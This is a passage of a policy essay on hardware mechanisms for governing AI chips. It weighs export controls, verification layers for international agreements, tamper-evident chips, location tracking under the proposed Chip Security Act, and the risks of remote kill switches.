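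The main reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Export controls had already given these companies a strong motive. An on-chip mechanism would probably speed up an effort already under way in China.

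The reply works less well for countries that can still buy freely. A government in Southeast Asia or the Gulf may have no plan to make its own chips, and could be content to depend on Nvidia until Nvidia's chips come with a switch that Washington controls. Huawei could then offer that government chips without the switch, if it had any to spare.

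## If a state can get round it, what is hardware enforcement good for?

Hardware enforcement could still delay a state that can get round it. In an appendix of open research questions, Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility that compute policy influences "not whether but when" a capability becomes available, as well as who gets it and for what purpose. On this view, no control on compute would last forever, because algorithms and chips keep improving. They leave open how far this view is correct.

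The delay could be anything from days to years. At the rate given earlier, the compute needed for a particular ability halves every eight months. A state that can get only half the compute for a model would therefore wait eight months, and a state with an eighth of it would wait two years. Higher prices would cause much shorter delays. If a state with a fixed budget paid 46 percent more per working chip, as in the chip-by-chip attack example, it would fall behind by a little over four months. The 3 percent surcharge from a single shared break would set it back less than two weeks.

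These figures assume that the state learns of better algorithms as soon as everyone else does, and the delays shrink if algorithms improve faster. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and other laboratories in adversarial countries are already working around hardware limits.

The extra time is worth little unless someone uses it. Sastry and colleagues want society to use the powerful compute that governments can still control to develop defenses against what others will later do with ungoverned compute. For instance, a government might use an early model to find and repair flaws in its power grid's software before a rival has a model that can exploit them. Sastry and colleagues also ask whether the abilities that spread will favor attackers or defenders. If attackers keep the advantage no matter how long defenders prepare, a delay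 only postpones the harm.

### Starting from the threat

In his blog post on the limitations of these mechanisms, Heim recommends that a government first identify the threat it fears, then the assurance it needs, and only then the chip feature that could provide that assurance. Sastry and colleagues write in a footnote that no mechanism can tell "good AI" from "bad AI". A chip can at most support something narrower, such as making training more expensive or keeping a model from training on biological data.

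A location report could help the government find out when a reseller in Malaysia diverts servers to China. A networking cap is meant to ensure that chips cannot work together in large numbers, as a very large training run requires. But the cap would be useless against a small biological model that a developer can train on a few chips.

Heim also judges a mechanism by what it adds to the tools a government already has. The United States keeps lists of foreign companies that may not freely buy sensitive goods, but CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company faster than investigators can uncover and list it. A hardware mechanism stays with the chip no matter which company buys it.

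The comparison with a ban is less flattering. Take a government that is deciding whether to sell a rival 500,000 chips:

| Policy | If the mechanism works | If the rival defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No chips | No chips |
| Sale of controlled chips | 500,000 chips for permitted uses | 500,000 chips for any use |
| Free sale | 500,000 chips for any use | 500,000 chips for any use |

A government that was going to allow the chip sale anyway has little to lose by adding a mechanism to restrain the rival, apart from the mechanism's cost and any customers it drives away. But a government that would otherwise have banned the sale is relying on the mechanism to work, because if it fails, the rival has more compute than it would have had under a ban.

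Even a mechanism that works perfectly could help the rival's forbidden projects, because the rival could move its online shopping and chatbots to the controlled chips and use its uncontrolled chips for the training run the seller wanted to prevent. A fair comparison with banning chip sales also has to count the ban's faults, because smugglers get round bans too, and a ban gives the rival's chip industry a captive market.

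Selling only small numbers of chips on these terms would limit the risk. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes cutting the number of chips that buyers in less trusted countries can get under a license exception. They could buy more, up to the original limit of 1,700, if the additional chips had a new "High Security" certification. If the mechanism failed, the buyer would gain hundreds of chips rather than hundreds of thousands.

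### Checking an agreement between states

Hardware serves a different purpose when states have agreed to limit AI and want to check on one another. In the July 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks, Miles Brundage and Heim consider rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. Brundage and Heim were also primary authors of the 2024 joint paper. The five conclude that states could eventually verify compliance through six largely independent layers, of which only the first depends on the security of the AI chip itself.

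| Layer | What it checks | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's signed reports on its own state and work | Basic versions exist, but are unproven against states |
| Network taps | Whether data entering and leaving the chips fits the declared work | Needs development and testing |
| Analog sensors | Whether physical signs, such as power use, fit the declared work | Sensors exist, but reading AI work from them is unproven |
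| Whistleblower programs | Whether insiders know of violations | Needs legal protection rather than new technology |
| Interviews | Whether the staff's accounts fit the declaration | Needs access to staff rather than new technology |
| Intelligence gathering | Whether the state has hidden projects or data centers | States already do it, with uneven success |

With several layers, the others can still expose a violation if one fails. If each of the six had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, a cheating state would escape them all about once in 64 attempts. If it also knew how to defeat the chip's security features, it would still escape the other five only about once in 32, whereas if enforcement relied on the chip alone, nothing else would be there to catch it.

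In practice, the layers would sometimes fail together. If a state hides a whole data center, nobody will have attached taps or sensors to the chips inside, and the uncontrolled chips there will not report their own activity. That leaves the three layers that depend on people, and an authoritarian government might weaken two of them by threatening anyone who talks to foreigners. Baker and his coauthors say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that the whole system needs guardrails against abuse of power.

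*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are also the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, data transfers and power use, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware. A secure meter might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, chip production may be too dispersed for a few governments to insist on the meter.

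The external methods also have gaps. Software has identified AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the data centers were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested how accurate the software is when the owner disguises the training. According to Ansari, no published study gives the rate of false alarms when inspectors rely on power use alone. Accusing a state of violating a treaty when it was only running a weather simulation could do real damage.

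States will also worry about what inspectors learn. Sastry and colleagues think monitoring a rival's computing jobs with current techniques is probably too intrusive for an international agreement. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem and developed "information barriers", which confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without revealing more about its design. Sastry and colleagues suggest pilot studies modelled on the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether seismographs could detect nuclear explosions.

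### Catching tampering instead of preventing it

Ansari argues that governments should demand tamper-evident chips rather than chips that no state can alter. Altering a tamper-evident chip leaves signs an inspector can find. This standard is closer to how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works, which relies on seals, cameras and inspections to discover whether a state has diverted nuclear material.

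This lower standard can be quite effective because inspectors do not have to examine every chip. In the earlier networking-cap example, a state needed to alter only 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors chose 300 chips at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. The state would risk exposure even if its engineers could open any chip cheaply.

Tamper evidence helps only if inspectors can recognize an altered chip and can choose which chips to inspect from the full stock, and if other states are willing to act on what the inspectors find. It therefore suits an agreement between states much better than export controls, because a state that has smuggled its chips will not invite anyone to inspect them.

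Sastry and colleagues compare AI development to the production of nuclear material. Miners and processors turn uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into reactor fuel or, with more enrichment, material for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models, some of them dangerous. Both processes are long, expensive and open to monitoring. The chip supply chain may be easier to monitor, since some steps have a single supplier, while the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

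Nuclear inspectors closely watch breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The AI equivalent would be the time a state needs to train a dangerous model once it stops complying. If training takes 90 days on 100,000 chips, and the state must first unlock them at a rate of 1,000 a day, it will need up to 190 days. A software flaw that unlocks every chip at once would cut this to about 90. So a lock that a state can certainly defeat might still double the warning time, provided the state does not prepare in secret and other governments have some response ready.

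The analogy fails in several places, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they would uranium. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and the model it helps produce has far more uses than enriched uranium. Most seriously, a state can copy a finished model. A weapon design is often useless without the material, but a state with stolen or published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can skip the training. Its breakout time would then be close to zero, however good the hardware controls on its chips were.

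The nuclear record is also mixed. The rules took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises, and North Korea built weapons partly with the help of illegal supply networks. Sastry and colleagues are nonetheless encouraged by the low rate of proliferation, which suggests that imperfect controls can work for a long time. But it has greatly helped that fissile material is hard to make and cannot be downloaded.

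### Tracking where chips go

Location verification is the closest of these ideas to becoming a legal requirement in the United States. The most promising version times a signal between a chip and a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the reply must come from within 200 kilometers of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but to make it seem closer, they would have to extract the secret key that identifies the chip and put it in another device near the server.

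Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in.

Jacob Feldgoise of CSET describes his team's study in Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The team found that, of five categories of method, only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but calls the amount of smuggling they would deter "unknowable". He thinks it is impossible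 to prevent all smuggling, and that disrupting large smuggling rings is a more sensible goal.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be hardware, firmware or software, but periodic audits at the buyer's site also count, so Commerce could satisfy the bill without requiring anything new in a chip.

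Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The one-year deadline also seems too slow to Rehman, though it roughly matches the pace that Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers feasible for several verification methods. The choice among methods may be another weakness. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as an option alongside inspections and pings, and an attestation from a dishonest reseller would be worth little.

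Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the annual defense package on December 3, 2026. The group includes the Chip Security Act, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the package, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, but it was not yet law in early December.

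Another bill in the group would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would then be using location checks to support a ban rather than to justify selling China more chips. By Heim's test, that avoids the main danger of a failed mechanism.

The checks would mostly catch middlemen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software-based checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would deter large data center projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. A state could do this if it found a cheap way to extract the keys. It could also disconnect its smuggled chips from the internet. The United States would know that some chips had stopped reporting and could refuse to supply the reseller again, but the state would keep the chips.

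Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a rented chip's location does not reveal who is using it. It also casts doubt on whether real-time tracking is feasible at scale. In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America.

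Nvidia has since begun to act on its own. On November 30, it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

### Who else could use an off switch?

The Chip Security Act stops well short of the remote enforcement that Sastry and colleagues describe. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of an earlier version, quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The advocacy group concludes that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause only prevents the law from being used to demand one.

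Critics think even a location feature could give attackers a new way into the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that such a feature could compromise the systems that rely on these chips, including those of American allies. The Foundation for American Innovation would address this by running the location pings inside security features the chips already have. That would limit the new code needed, but any flaw in those features would matter more.

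An off switch would be a much more valuable target for attackers than location reports. An attacker who took over the location reports could send investigators to the wrong country, but one who took over the switch could cause the shutdowns that Sastry and colleagues fear. Putting the switch on more chips makes it more useful for enforcement but also increases this danger.

The legitimate holder might abuse it too. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies could try to exploit state control of compute for their own ends, and that centralized power can suppress dissent. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), a response to proposals that included RAND's, argues that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral American shutdown. It adds that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried to put a kill switch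 in products used in the United States.

Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators may do, enforced by judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports. Those safeguards could protect an American company fairly well, but they would do little for a foreign government that lost its data centers during a trade dispute.
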